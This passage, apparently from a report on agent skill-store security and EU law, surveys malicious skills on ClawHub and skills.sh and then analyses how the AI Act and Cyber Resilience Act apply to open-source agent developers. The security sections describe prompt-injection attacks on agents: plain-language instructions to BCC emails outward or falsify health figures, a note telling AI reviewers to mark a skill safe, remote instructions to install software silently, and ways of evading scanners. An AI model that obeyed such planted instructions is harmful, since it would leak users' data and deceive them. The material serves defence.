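In February, ClawHub began letting users report skills, and it hid any skill that more than three people had reported. This works for obvious fakes, but users won't report a skill that copies their passwords without their noticing. A handful of accounts could also get a competitor's legitimate skill hidden.

OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, which runs each file through about 70 antivirus engines. ESET, itself an antivirus maker, cautioned that only a small subset of those engines could analyse skills. VirusTotal also uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read the whole skill and summarise what it does, regardless of its description.

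Koc and colleagues describe the rest of the process. One scanner searches the text and code for dangerous patterns. Another, Nvidia's SkillSpector, looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. ClawHub's own reviewer, ClawScan, is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in nearly all cases. It weighs these results along with the skill's origin and any earlier moderation, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub blocks downloads of malicious skills. People mostly get involved later, when someone reports a skill or appeals.

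At the end of May, ClawScan rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means users should look more closely before trusting a skill. A label that covers more than a third of the store is hard to act on, and users will probably learn to ignore it.

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, only 468 were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues argue that this disagreement is useful because each scanner checks for something different. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 7%, but that figure is low because it had no result for 192 of them. It flagged all 14 of the others.

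In 50 of the 206 cases, no scanner had flagged the skill, and ClawScan reached its verdict from the skill's origin and moderation history. Knowing who published a skill can therefore help even when its files look harmless.

The share of skills judged malicious was 12% in Koi's first audit and 0.3% in ClawHub's verdicts. The lower figure suggests that the checks helped, but the two figures are defined differently, and ClawHub's verdicts can't count the malicious skills it missed.

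### False alarms

In one month, OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious, according to OpenClaw. If each appeal took 15 minutes, together they would have taken 115 hours, nearly three weeks of full-time work for one person. Those authors also lost time and may have lost users.

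Most false alarms are hard to avoid because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a store has 10,000 skills, 30 of them malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would raise 27 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Only about one flag in 20 would be right.

A small firm called Workloft had a similar experience with SkillSpector. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports 276 serious findings from a scan of 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob read all the findings. None were malicious, and 269 were wrong, some because a skill had quoted an attack to tell the agent to ignore it. The scanner did block nine of the ten malicious skills they planted as a test. An earlier Workloft test, *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026), found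 that nearly all of the 15 flagged skills were official plugins from the company that made the agent. Both tests left out SkillSpector's optional language model, which might have cleared some of the flagged items.

Scanners can also misjudge a skill by examining too little of it. Academic researchers found that far fewer flags remained when they read each skill together with its whole repository. A script that looks alarming on its own may be an ordinary part of a larger project.

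Some flags on legitimate skills are justified. ClawScan marked a skill for controlling Roku televisions as suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had written it. The skill also accepted commands through the chat app Telegram, which its description didn't make clear. A flag like this is useful if it identifies what the author should fix.

### Old tricks that still worked

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings in June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

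Two of the five posed as assistants for stock traders and installed data-stealing programs on Macs. They used almost the same fake requirement as the February campaign. One account published both on 17 May, months after the store began scanning. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

A third skill evaded the scanners with 22 megabytes of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Acting on JFrog's report would have stopped it without any new technology. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

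Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the company's researchers got malicious test skills past the scanners used by ClawHub, skills.sh and Cisco, and that three of the four skills took less than an hour to make. An attacker can run a public scanner as often as they like and publish a skill only when it passes. The scanner's developers don't see the failed attempts.

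Malicious skills were still circulating in November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes copies of popular coding skills that install a password-stealing program on Windows. On 26 November, the security company AIR counted 487 public repositories with the malicious files, of which 413 were forks. Both that article and Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* report that one of the skills was still listed on skills.sh as having passed three security audits.

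Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. That seems right, but an unreliable scanner is still useful for removing hundreds of identical copies of a malicious skill with little effort, as long as users don't treat a pass as proof of safety.

### Instructions in plain language

Antivirus programs look for harmful code, but a skill can do harm without any. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills that people had submitted to the service by October. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code because the attack was written in ordinary sentences for the agent to follow.

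One skill for writing sales emails included an instruction to BCC every message to an outside address. This would have the same effect as the malicious line in postmark-mcp, but required no programming. Another skill, which looked up World Health Organization figures, included an instruction to always report malaria in Nigeria as zero. An antivirus engine would not flag either instruction.

VirusTotal's figures come from its own data and don't measure the share of malicious skills in any store. People may be more likely to submit a skill that already worries them, so the 18.5% of submissions that were malicious probably overstates the danger of a random download. In February, Snyk found malicious code in all 76 of its confirmed cases. This seems to contradict VirusTotal's findings, probably because Snyk counted harmful commands written into the instructions as code. Attackers may also have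 changed their methods since then.

Authors hid the instruction in only 90 of these 6,637 skills, for instance below hundreds of blank lines or in invisible characters. A person who reads the file can therefore find most attacks, provided they recognise them. VirusTotal recommends reading the raw file to the end, since a web page may leave out text that the agent will see.

A language model can judge plain sentences better than an antivirus engine can, but an attacker can also include text meant to mislead the model. One skill in VirusTotal's collection ended with a prompt injection aimed at the store, a note telling automated reviewers that the skill had passed an audit and that they should mark it safe. VirusTotal caught it, but Trail of Bits got past a scanner with a more believable explanation.

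Even a careful reader can find a skill's intent hard to judge. Another of Unit 42's five skills gave financial advice and always used links that earned its publisher a commission. Many websites do this legally, but here the user would see the recommendation as the agent's own advice, and the links came from a domain with a record of attacks. The fifth skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new coin, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. Neither skill needed to break into a system, so a reviewer would have had to understand how each scheme made money.

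### Content that the skill fetches later

A store can only review what it receives. If a skill sends the agent to a web page for further instructions, the page's owner can change those instructions after the review.

AIR tested this in June 2026 with a skill for designing web pages. The skill told the agent to follow the documentation for Stitch, a Google design tool, and to install whatever it required without bothering the user. The link went to a lookalike site that AIR controlled. According to *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), apart from the wrong address, an honest developer might write the same instructions for new software.

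AIR changed the linked page after the skill passed review. The new version only collected the user's email address, although it could have done much more. The Hacker News (2026) reported that every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and says it reached about 26,000 agents, a figure that *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes to the company. Hoppe could confirm from GitHub's records that the skill had been reviewed and accepted into a public collection. The file was still there in late September, three months after AIR published its results.

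AIR, which sells protection against this weakness, counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that take instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE. Together they have 6.7 million installations. Most of those sources are presumably harmless, but someone could later use any of them to change what the agent does.

Banning skills that fetch outside content would remove too many of them. Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetch material from third parties, often because that is their purpose, as with a skill that summarises news. A narrower ban could cover the 2.9% that fetch something and run it directly, but AIR's skill might have escaped this rule too, because it contained no download command, only an instruction to follow the linked documentation and install what was needed.

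The harness is better placed to help than the store because it runs while the agent acts. It can require the user's approval before the agent installs software, whatever page suggested it. The store can at least list every outside address that a skill uses, so a user or reviewer might notice a wrong one.

### Changes after approval

A skill can also change after it is published. In August 2026 the security company Zenity described a campaign on skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills, published the copies and later added code that stole credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of these skills, a number that also comes from a security company.

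Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the malicious skills. People who had already installed one still had to delete it themselves.

A store can scan each new version before users get it, as ClawHub does. This is harder for a store that only links to a repository, because the developer can edit the files there at any time. A new scan has the same weaknesses as the first. Showing what has changed since the last approved version would be more useful, because one added line is easier to judge than a whole skill.

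Trail of Bits recommends pinning a version, which protects users only if the software checks that the files it receives match that version. In the September 2026 case known as Plugin4Shell, the software did not check this. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, and it would not have helped in AIR's test, because the skill never changed.

### How other stores compare

Stores differ in whom they let publish, whether a person reviews submissions and what happens afterwards. The table compares ClawHub with the official MCP registry, a curated directory (such as a company's approved list or Trail of Bits' skill collection) and Google's store for browser extensions.

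| Store | Who can publish | Human review before listing | Later changes | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account | No; people handle reports and appeals | Automated scan of each version | Deletes the skill and can ban the publisher |
| Official MCP registry | Anyone who controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name | No | A server can change its description or address under the same name | Removes the listing |
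| Curated directory | Developers the curator accepts | Yes | The curator can approve each update | Removes the listing |
| Chrome Web Store | Anyone who registers and pays a small fee | For some extensions, after automated checks | Google reviews updates too | Can also disable copies already installed |

The MCP registry's identity check makes it harder to pose as a known company, which would have been useful against postmark-mcp, but it doesn't show that the code is safe. Skills often lack an identity check. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that anyone can call their skill "official" or "verified" unless the store enforces the label, and that two skills can have the same name.

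Google's store has two safeguards that most skill stores lack. It forbids extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere, which addresses part of the problem that AIR demonstrated. It can also disable a malicious extension in people's browsers before they learn of the problem. A skill store could do something similar if the harness regularly checked installed skills against a list of withdrawn ones. That would also let the store's operator disable a tool that people rely on, so a mistake would do more harm than a wrong label does.

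Stricter stores also fail. Koc and colleagues cite research that found many rule-breaking browser extensions resembled ones the stores had already caught, and some stayed available after being discovered. They also cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers could publish under almost any name and change how a skill worked after approval. Amazon had far more money than a volunteer project, so funding alone doesn't solve these problems.

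Curated directories avoid many of these problems by accepting few submissions. Trail of Bits advises organisations to use them and to keep agents with sensitive access away from ClawHub and skills.sh. This is good advice for a company with someone to choose the skills, but it is less helpful to an individual who wants an unusual skill that no curator has reviewed.

### What stricter review would cost

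A store like ClawHub cannot realistically have a person read every skill. Snyk saw more than 500 new skills a day in early February. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 16 people working eight hours a day, including weekends. The OpenClaw Foundation's first paid team had ten people, all of whom had other work.

The store could choose to read only the skills that contain code, which were about one in ten in the data from Koc and colleagues. But judging by VirusTotal's figures, this would probably miss most of the malicious skills.

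A better approach might be to let anyone publish at once, label new skills as unreviewed, and have a person read a skill when it reaches a certain number of installations, say 1,000. Few skills would reach that number. An attacker who faked installations to climb the rankings would only trigger the review sooner. The first 1,000 users would still take a risk, but they could see from the label that the skill was unreviewed.

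A limit on new accounts would also put little burden on honest developers. Most hobbyists would never notice a limit of five skills in an account's first month, though someone like the developer who published 80 healthcare skills would need an exception. Under that limit, the publisher with 314 skills would have needed 63 accounts. Determined attackers can open more accounts or take over old ones. In the November campaign, AIR found that someone had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malicious files to 20 real developers' repositories.

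Requiring identity documents and higher fees is harder to justify. These requirements would deter some criminals, but also students, people with good reasons to stay anonymous and anyone giving away a small tool for free. They also wouldn't stop a known developer from turning malicious. For example, the account behind postmark-mcp appeared to belong to a real engineer.

If the store makes mistakes, any stricter rule is hardest on newcomers. A well-known company can survive a wrong flag because people already trust it, but a first-time developer may lose their only users. ClawHub should therefore tell developers exactly which line or permission caused a flag, and answer appeals quickly. A developer who can quickly fix a vague description may not need to appeal, which would leave moderators more time for reports like JFrog's.

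## The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source software

Unlike ClawHub's rules, which apply only to skills on ClawHub, the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems wherever people download them. It covers developers anywhere in the world who supply a system in the EU. The Act has an exemption for open-source software, but it probably covers few independent developers of agents. Even without it, most have few obligations under the Act.

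The Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026, postponing several duties but leaving the open-source exemption unchanged. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording on scope and definitions.

### Is the tool an AI system?

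Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or decisions. An agent like OpenClaw fits this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats agents as AI systems, because an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface.

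Most MCP servers probably don't fit the Act's definition of an AI system. A connector like postmark-mcp receives a request, sends an email and returns a confirmation, always by rules that a programmer wrote. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) explains that recital 12 excludes software that works only by such rules. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which aren't binding but guide its interpretation.) A skill that consists only of text is probably not an AI system by itself either, although it becomes part of one when an agent loads it. The open-source exemption therefore probably makes no difference to thousands of small connectors and skills.

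### Is the developer a provider?

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers. Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. One person working alone can be a provider, even if the tool is free.

Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". Article 3 doesn't define commercial activity. A student who gives away a mail agent probably isn't engaged in one, but a company that gives away an agent to attract customers for a paid service probably is. OpenClaw was similar to the student's agent when Steinberger released it as an experiment. It is harder to classify now that it has a foundation, paid staff and corporate sponsors.

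Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either directly to a deployer or for one's own use. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The definition of putting into service doesn't mention commercial activity, so a hobbyist who sets up an agent for a friend's accounting firm could become a provider without running a business. A hobbyist who only publishes code for download can more easily argue that they didn't supply it directly to a deployer.

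Article 2(10) also exempts people from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes. This exemption does not cover developers, so someone who publishes an agent that other people use for their private mail can still be its provider.

### What Article 2(12) exempts

Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to AI systems "released under free and open-source licences". There are three exceptions:

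- **Prohibited practices (Article 5).** These include harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 December 2026 they also include AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer can break this rule without intending such use, if the tool foreseeably produces the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer released the tool, since nobody can recall every copy of open-source code.
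- **High-risk systems.** These are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.
- **Transparency (Article 50).** Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it.

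Article 50 matters most for agents, because language models produce text. According to the European Commission, its transparency rules apply to any agent intended to interact with people or generate content. The duty to mark AI-generated content has an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing, such as correcting spelling, but an agent that writes whole email replies does more than that. Most personal agents therefore seem to fall outside the open-source exemption.

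*The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from the law firm Orrick, concludes that the open-source exemption has "little practical effect" because its exceptions cover most of the Act's obligations. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide from the Linux Foundation's European branch, adds that the only systems still exempt are those with minimal or no risk, which have no obligations anyway.

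Article 4 requires all providers and deployers of AI systems, including minimal-risk ones, to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. The exemption removes that duty for an open-source tool that falls under none of the three exceptions, though this makes little difference to a developer with no staff.

### When an open-source tool counts as monetised

A developer can also lose the exemption by making money from the tool. Under recital 103, AI components that developers charge for or otherwise monetise should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. Orrick notes that paid technical support and other services can count as monetisation. Publishing code in an open repository does not in itself count.

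Suppose a developer publishes a mail agent for free and then offers to host it for €5 a month. The hosted version has a price, so the exemption should not cover it. Whether the exemption covers the free code is less clear, because the hosting is a related paid service. Under the recital, some uses of personal data also count as monetisation, for instance if a developer gives away the agent and sells statistics about its users' mail.

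Recital 103 makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. A lone developer may therefore keep the exemption when selling support to a local bakery but lose it when selling the same support to a bank. The recital doesn't mention donations. Small monthly sponsorships from users probably don't affect the exemption, but sponsorship in exchange for priority support looks more like a sale.

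### Does the exemption remove any security duty?

The open-source exemption never removes the AI Act's cybersecurity duty. That duty, in Article 15, covers only high-risk systems, and the exemption doesn't apply to those. The developer of a high-risk open-source agent therefore owes the duty, while an agent that isn't high-risk would fall outside Article 15 even without the exemption.

An ordinary inbox agent that drafts replies would have the same duties with or without an open-source licence, assuming its developer is a provider:

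| Duty | Open-source inbox agent | Closed-source inbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | None | None |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Applies | Applies |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Applies | Applies |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Applies, because Article 50 ends the exemption | Applies |

The OpenClaw flaw that let attackers steal the gateway's token through a malicious link would not have breached Article 15 in an ordinary personal installation, even if OpenClaw had been a commercial, closed-source product. Repealing the exemption would not change this.

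### One mail agent, three uses

Suppose a developer named Ana publishes a free, open-source agent that reads email, sorts it into folders and drafts replies. It runs on a commercial model. Her documentation describes it as a helper for personal mail. Three people use it in different ways.

| Use | Provider | Deployer | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's private inbox | Ana, if her activity is commercial; otherwise perhaps nobody | Nobody | Marking AI-written text |
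| A furniture shop's customer chat | Probably the shop | The shop | Telling customers that they are talking to an AI, and marking its text |
| A recruitment agency's ranking of applicants | The agency | The agency | The full set of high-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 |

Ben is not a deployer under the AI Act, because he uses the agent only for his own private mail. If a bug in Ana's code exposes his messages, she has not broken any security duty under the Act. Whether she owes him compensation depends on liability law.

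The shop connects Ana's agent to its website as a customer chat called "Sofa Helper". The shop is a deployer because it uses the agent for business. It is probably also the provider, because it put the chat into use under its own name and for a purpose Ana didn't offer. Austria's regulator, RTR, notes that one party can hold several roles at once. One line at the top of the chat window would be enough to tell customers they are talking to an AI. If Ana had advertised a customer-chat mode as part of a business, she would probably have been responsible for building in that notice, and her open-source licence would not have exempted her.

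The agency has the agent read CVs and rank the applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. The agency would therefore have to manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight, write technical documentation and register the system in an EU database. It would also have to protect the agent against attacks, such as the hidden instruction in a CV that David C described. The agency would have to assess whether the system complies, but it could do this itself, because under Annex III only biometric systems currently need an outside body.

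#### What Ana still owes

Once the agency becomes the provider, Ana is no longer the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) requires her to cooperate with the agency. She might have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give the agency technical access for testing. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

She can avoid all this by clearly stating that her agent is not to be changed into a high-risk system. It is unclear whether the duty would apply to a hobbyist who never placed the tool on the market, but adding one sentence to the documentation is easy and would protect her if it does. She should not make the statement a ban in the licence, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, requires that people can use a system for any purpose.

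Ana could also lose the exemption through her own advertising. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, promotional material and statements. If she writes on her project page that the agent "finds your best job candidates", she may herself become the provider of a high-risk system, which the exemption does not cover.

#### When a user adds the risky purpose

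A user can give an agent a new purpose without changing its code. If a café owner who uses Ana's agent for work email asks it to rank ten job applicants, the owner may, on a literal reading of Article 25, have become the provider of a high-risk system. A regulator would be unlikely to pursue a single request, but regular use for hiring would be harder to excuse.

Some uses in the Annex III areas are not high-risk because they pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. An agent that only sorts applications by job title might not be high-risk, but the provider would still have to document its assessment and register the system. An agent that ranks the applicants is much more likely to be high-risk, since it affects who gets the job.

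#### People who supply a component

Suppose the agency also uses a calendar connector by another hobbyist, Carl, to arrange interviews. Providers of high-risk systems normally need written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under an open-source licence from this requirement. Carl therefore doesn't have to sign an agreement or answer the agency's questions.

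This relief is probably more useful to hobbyists than the general exemption, because it still applies when someone else builds a high-risk system. It does not cover general-purpose models. Its list also omits complete AI systems, so it clearly protects Carl's connector but may not protect Ana's agent.

### Rules for the model company

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind Ana's agent. These rules apply to the company that provides the model, and Ana doesn't become a model provider by sending requests to the model.

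Osborne lists four basic duties for model providers: writing technical documentation, giving information to developers who build on the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in whether it is classed as posing systemic risk.

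Open-source models have a separate exemption from the one for systems. It removes the duties to write technical documentation and inform other developers, but not the duties about copyright and training data. According to the Act's *Recital 104*, an open licence is not enough to excuse a provider whose model poses systemic risk.

The model rules could give Ana better information about the model's limits, but they would not fix a weakness in her harness. For example, her agent could store its users' passwords in a plain text file even if the model company protected its model perfectly.

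The EU's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include OpenAI's Codex. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most others, so they would usually oversee an independent harness that runs on someone else's model.

### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission considers the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover agents, and does not treat them as a separate legal category. But it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office has invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including the safety and security of agents.

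The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. Authorities use the code to identify which technologies an organisation can assess, and it creates no new duty for people who write agents.

### Dates now in force

The following dates come from the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the Digital Omnibus.

| Date | What starts to apply |
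|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on sexual material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
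| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Many older guides for open-source developers, including Osborne's, still give August 2026 as the start of the Annex III duties. The Omnibus postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties for such systems begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. This may not protect an open-source tool for long, since active projects change every week. Fixing a bug should not count as a significant change, but letting a tool that ranks applicants reject them on its own might.

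### Is the exemption too vague?

Kazeeva objects that the Act never defines an AI system released under a free and open-source licence. Readers must infer the meaning from provisions about models, which are inconsistent. On one reading, recital 102 accepts either an open licence or published details of the model, while Article 53(2) requires both. Hartnett (2024), in *An AI Act update*, called the treatment of open-source systems an area of "confusion and concern".

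Agents make the problem worse. OpenClaw's code is open, but it often runs on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the "AI system" includes the model, OpenClaw is not open-source when it runs on Claude, though it might be when it runs on an open model. The legal status of the same code could then depend on which model the user chooses. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which the Act doesn't adopt, requires access to the code, the model's parameters and information about its training data, so a system that includes a closed model would not meet it.

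Kazeeva concludes that the Act discourages people from contributing to European open-source projects and maintaining them. This is plausible, because a volunteer can't pay a lawyer to interpret a recital. But Steinberger still started OpenClaw in Vienna more than a year after the Act entered into force. For an ordinary mail agent, a wrong guess about the exemption also matters little, because few duties depend on it. Developers would benefit from clear examples of what counts as commercial activity and of when a user makes a tool high-risk by putting it to a new purpose.

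### Does the Act leave powerful agents unregulated?

The opposite objection is that the Act requires too little of agents with extensive access. It classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so a simple program that only scores CVs is high-risk, while a personal agent that can run any command, read every email and spend its owner's money may be subject only to transparency duties.

The European Commission says that systems outside the regulated categories "remain unregulated", and that these made up an estimated 85% of AI systems when it prepared the law. It published its proposal in 2021, before AutoGPT and later agents, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many of today's agents the Act covers or how much harm they could do.

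This objection is largely right about security, but the open-source exemption does not cause the gap, because closed-source agents have it too. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can change it, but adding all agents with broad access would be a poor solution. The list is organised by use, and the change would require even a student with a weekend project to have a risk management system and an entry in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified some paperwork for small businesses, but many hobbyists would probably still stop publishing or ignore the rules.

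A basic duty to fix known flaws and ship safe default settings would suit these tools better. The EU has put general security duties for software in a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

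## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: hobbyists, foundations and sellers

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It can apply to a mail agent regardless of what people use it for, but only if the developer supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Most hobbyists who give their tools away aren't doing so as a commercial activity, so the Act probably doesn't apply to them.

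The Act entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### What a manufacturer must do

The manufacturer is whoever places a product on the market under their own name, which can be one person working alone. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide, describe the main duties. Before December 2027, a developer who sells an agent has to prepare to:

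- Assess the product's security risks. The developer can't accept a serious risk just because reducing it would be expensive, and may have to redesign the product or remove a feature.
- Ship the product with secure defaults. For example, if a program supports both a secure protocol and an older one, the secure one should be on by default.
- Document how the product meets the requirements and add the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity. Developers can assess most kinds of product themselves, but the Act lists some important and critical products that can need a stricter procedure.
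- Test the product regularly and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, including those in other people's components. The period is at least five years, unless people will probably use the product for less time.

A lone developer who sells an agent in January 2028 could owe its users security fixes for five years, until January 2033. The developer could argue for a shorter period because agents change quickly, and under certain conditions may fix only the latest version if users can upgrade for free.

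The duty to ship secure defaults could also change how agents work. Some agents, like OpenClaw, run commands by default without asking for approval. If a company sells such an agent, its risk assessment must cover foreseeable uses, such as connecting the agent to a mailbox that receives messages from strangers, even if the company says the agent is meant for one careful owner.

#### Reports within 24 hours

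Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a more detailed notification. Its final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. All three go to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform that opened on 11 September.

Suppose a seller confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its mail agent. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the seller releases a fix on Friday, the final report is due within two weeks of that release. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the first two deadlines run from the moment an initial assessment makes the seller reasonably certain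 of the exploitation. The platform doesn't record that moment, so sellers need to record it themselves.

Most of OpenClaw's 1,309 advisories would have triggered the 24-hour rule only if someone was already using the flaw in attacks. The rule might not have ended Cline's 39 days of silence either, because nobody had confirmed that the flaw Khan reported was being exploited. The flaw was also in Cline's build automation, and Orrick notes that a manufacturer's internal build systems don't count as remote parts of its product. The rogue release that followed is more likely to have required a report. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and a thief publishing software under the maker's name would probably be one.

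### When free software counts as commercial

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will probably follow it. A March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), explains the open-source rules with examples. Orrick's summary of the final version gives the same main rules.

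Under the Act, responsibility for an open-source tool lies with whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases. People who only contribute code have no duties, even if they have permission to change the repository, so nearly all of OpenClaw's contributors fall outside the Act.

Whether the responsible person is acting commercially depends on how they make money from the tool. Suppose a developer named Mia publishes a free, open-source mail agent and considers several ways to pay for her work:

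| What Mia does | Does she place the agent on the market? |
|---|---|
| Adds a donation link | No, even if donations exceed her costs |
| Gives security updates only to donors | Yes, because the donation works as a price |
| Offers optional training or technical help for a fee | No |
| Sells an edition that includes technical help | Usually yes, for that edition |
| Requires users to share personal data for advertising | Yes |
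| Sells other services through the agent | Yes |

Selling an edition with technical help is "usually" commercial, but the draft makes an exception for individuals. Mia can charge for support bundled with the agent if the price covers only her actual costs, including reasonable living expenses. If the project costs her €2,000 a year and she needs €25,000 to live on, she could perhaps take in €27,000 and remain outside the Act. But the draft doesn't define "reasonable", so she would be taking a risk.

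The rule on donations is also less certain than it appears in the table. Recital 15 of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), treats donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but also states that accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial. The Commission relies on the second statement and interprets it generously. A hobbyist who receives a few hundred euros a month has little to worry about, but a developer who makes a large profit from donations would depend on a court agreeing with the Commission.

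Personal data is a harder problem for agents. Under recital 15, a free tool can be commercial if its users must let it process their personal data for any reason other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Read literally, this would make almost every mail agent commercial, because an agent can't read mail without processing personal data. That can't be the intention, since the rule is about developers who profit from data, and Mia never receives the mail if her agent runs on the user's own computer. Her case would be weaker if she required users to send her their conversations so that she could improve the agent's replies.

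### Five makers

The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support open-source software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, so an individual can't be one. It gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep that software viable.

| Maker | Status | Main duties | Can authorities fine it? |
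|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who takes donations | Outside the Act | None | No |
| Individual with a free and a paid edition | Manufacturer of the paid edition; the free one is outside the Act | All manufacturer duties for the paid edition | Yes, for the paid edition |
| Company with a free and a paid edition | Manufacturer of the paid edition and steward of the free one | All manufacturer duties for the paid edition, steward duties for the free one | Yes, for the paid edition only |
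| Non-profit foundation that supports a free agent for commercial use | Steward | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting | No |
| Firm that builds someone else's free agent into its product | Manufacturer of its own product | All manufacturer duties, including checks on the agent | Yes |

An individual and a company could sell identical software but have different duties. If Mia sells a paid edition in her own name, the Act doesn't cover her free one. If she sets up a company, perhaps to protect her savings, and it publishes both editions, the company becomes steward of the free edition. This shouldn't deter her, because a steward's duties are fairly light and the European Commission confirms that stewards don't face administrative fines under the Act.

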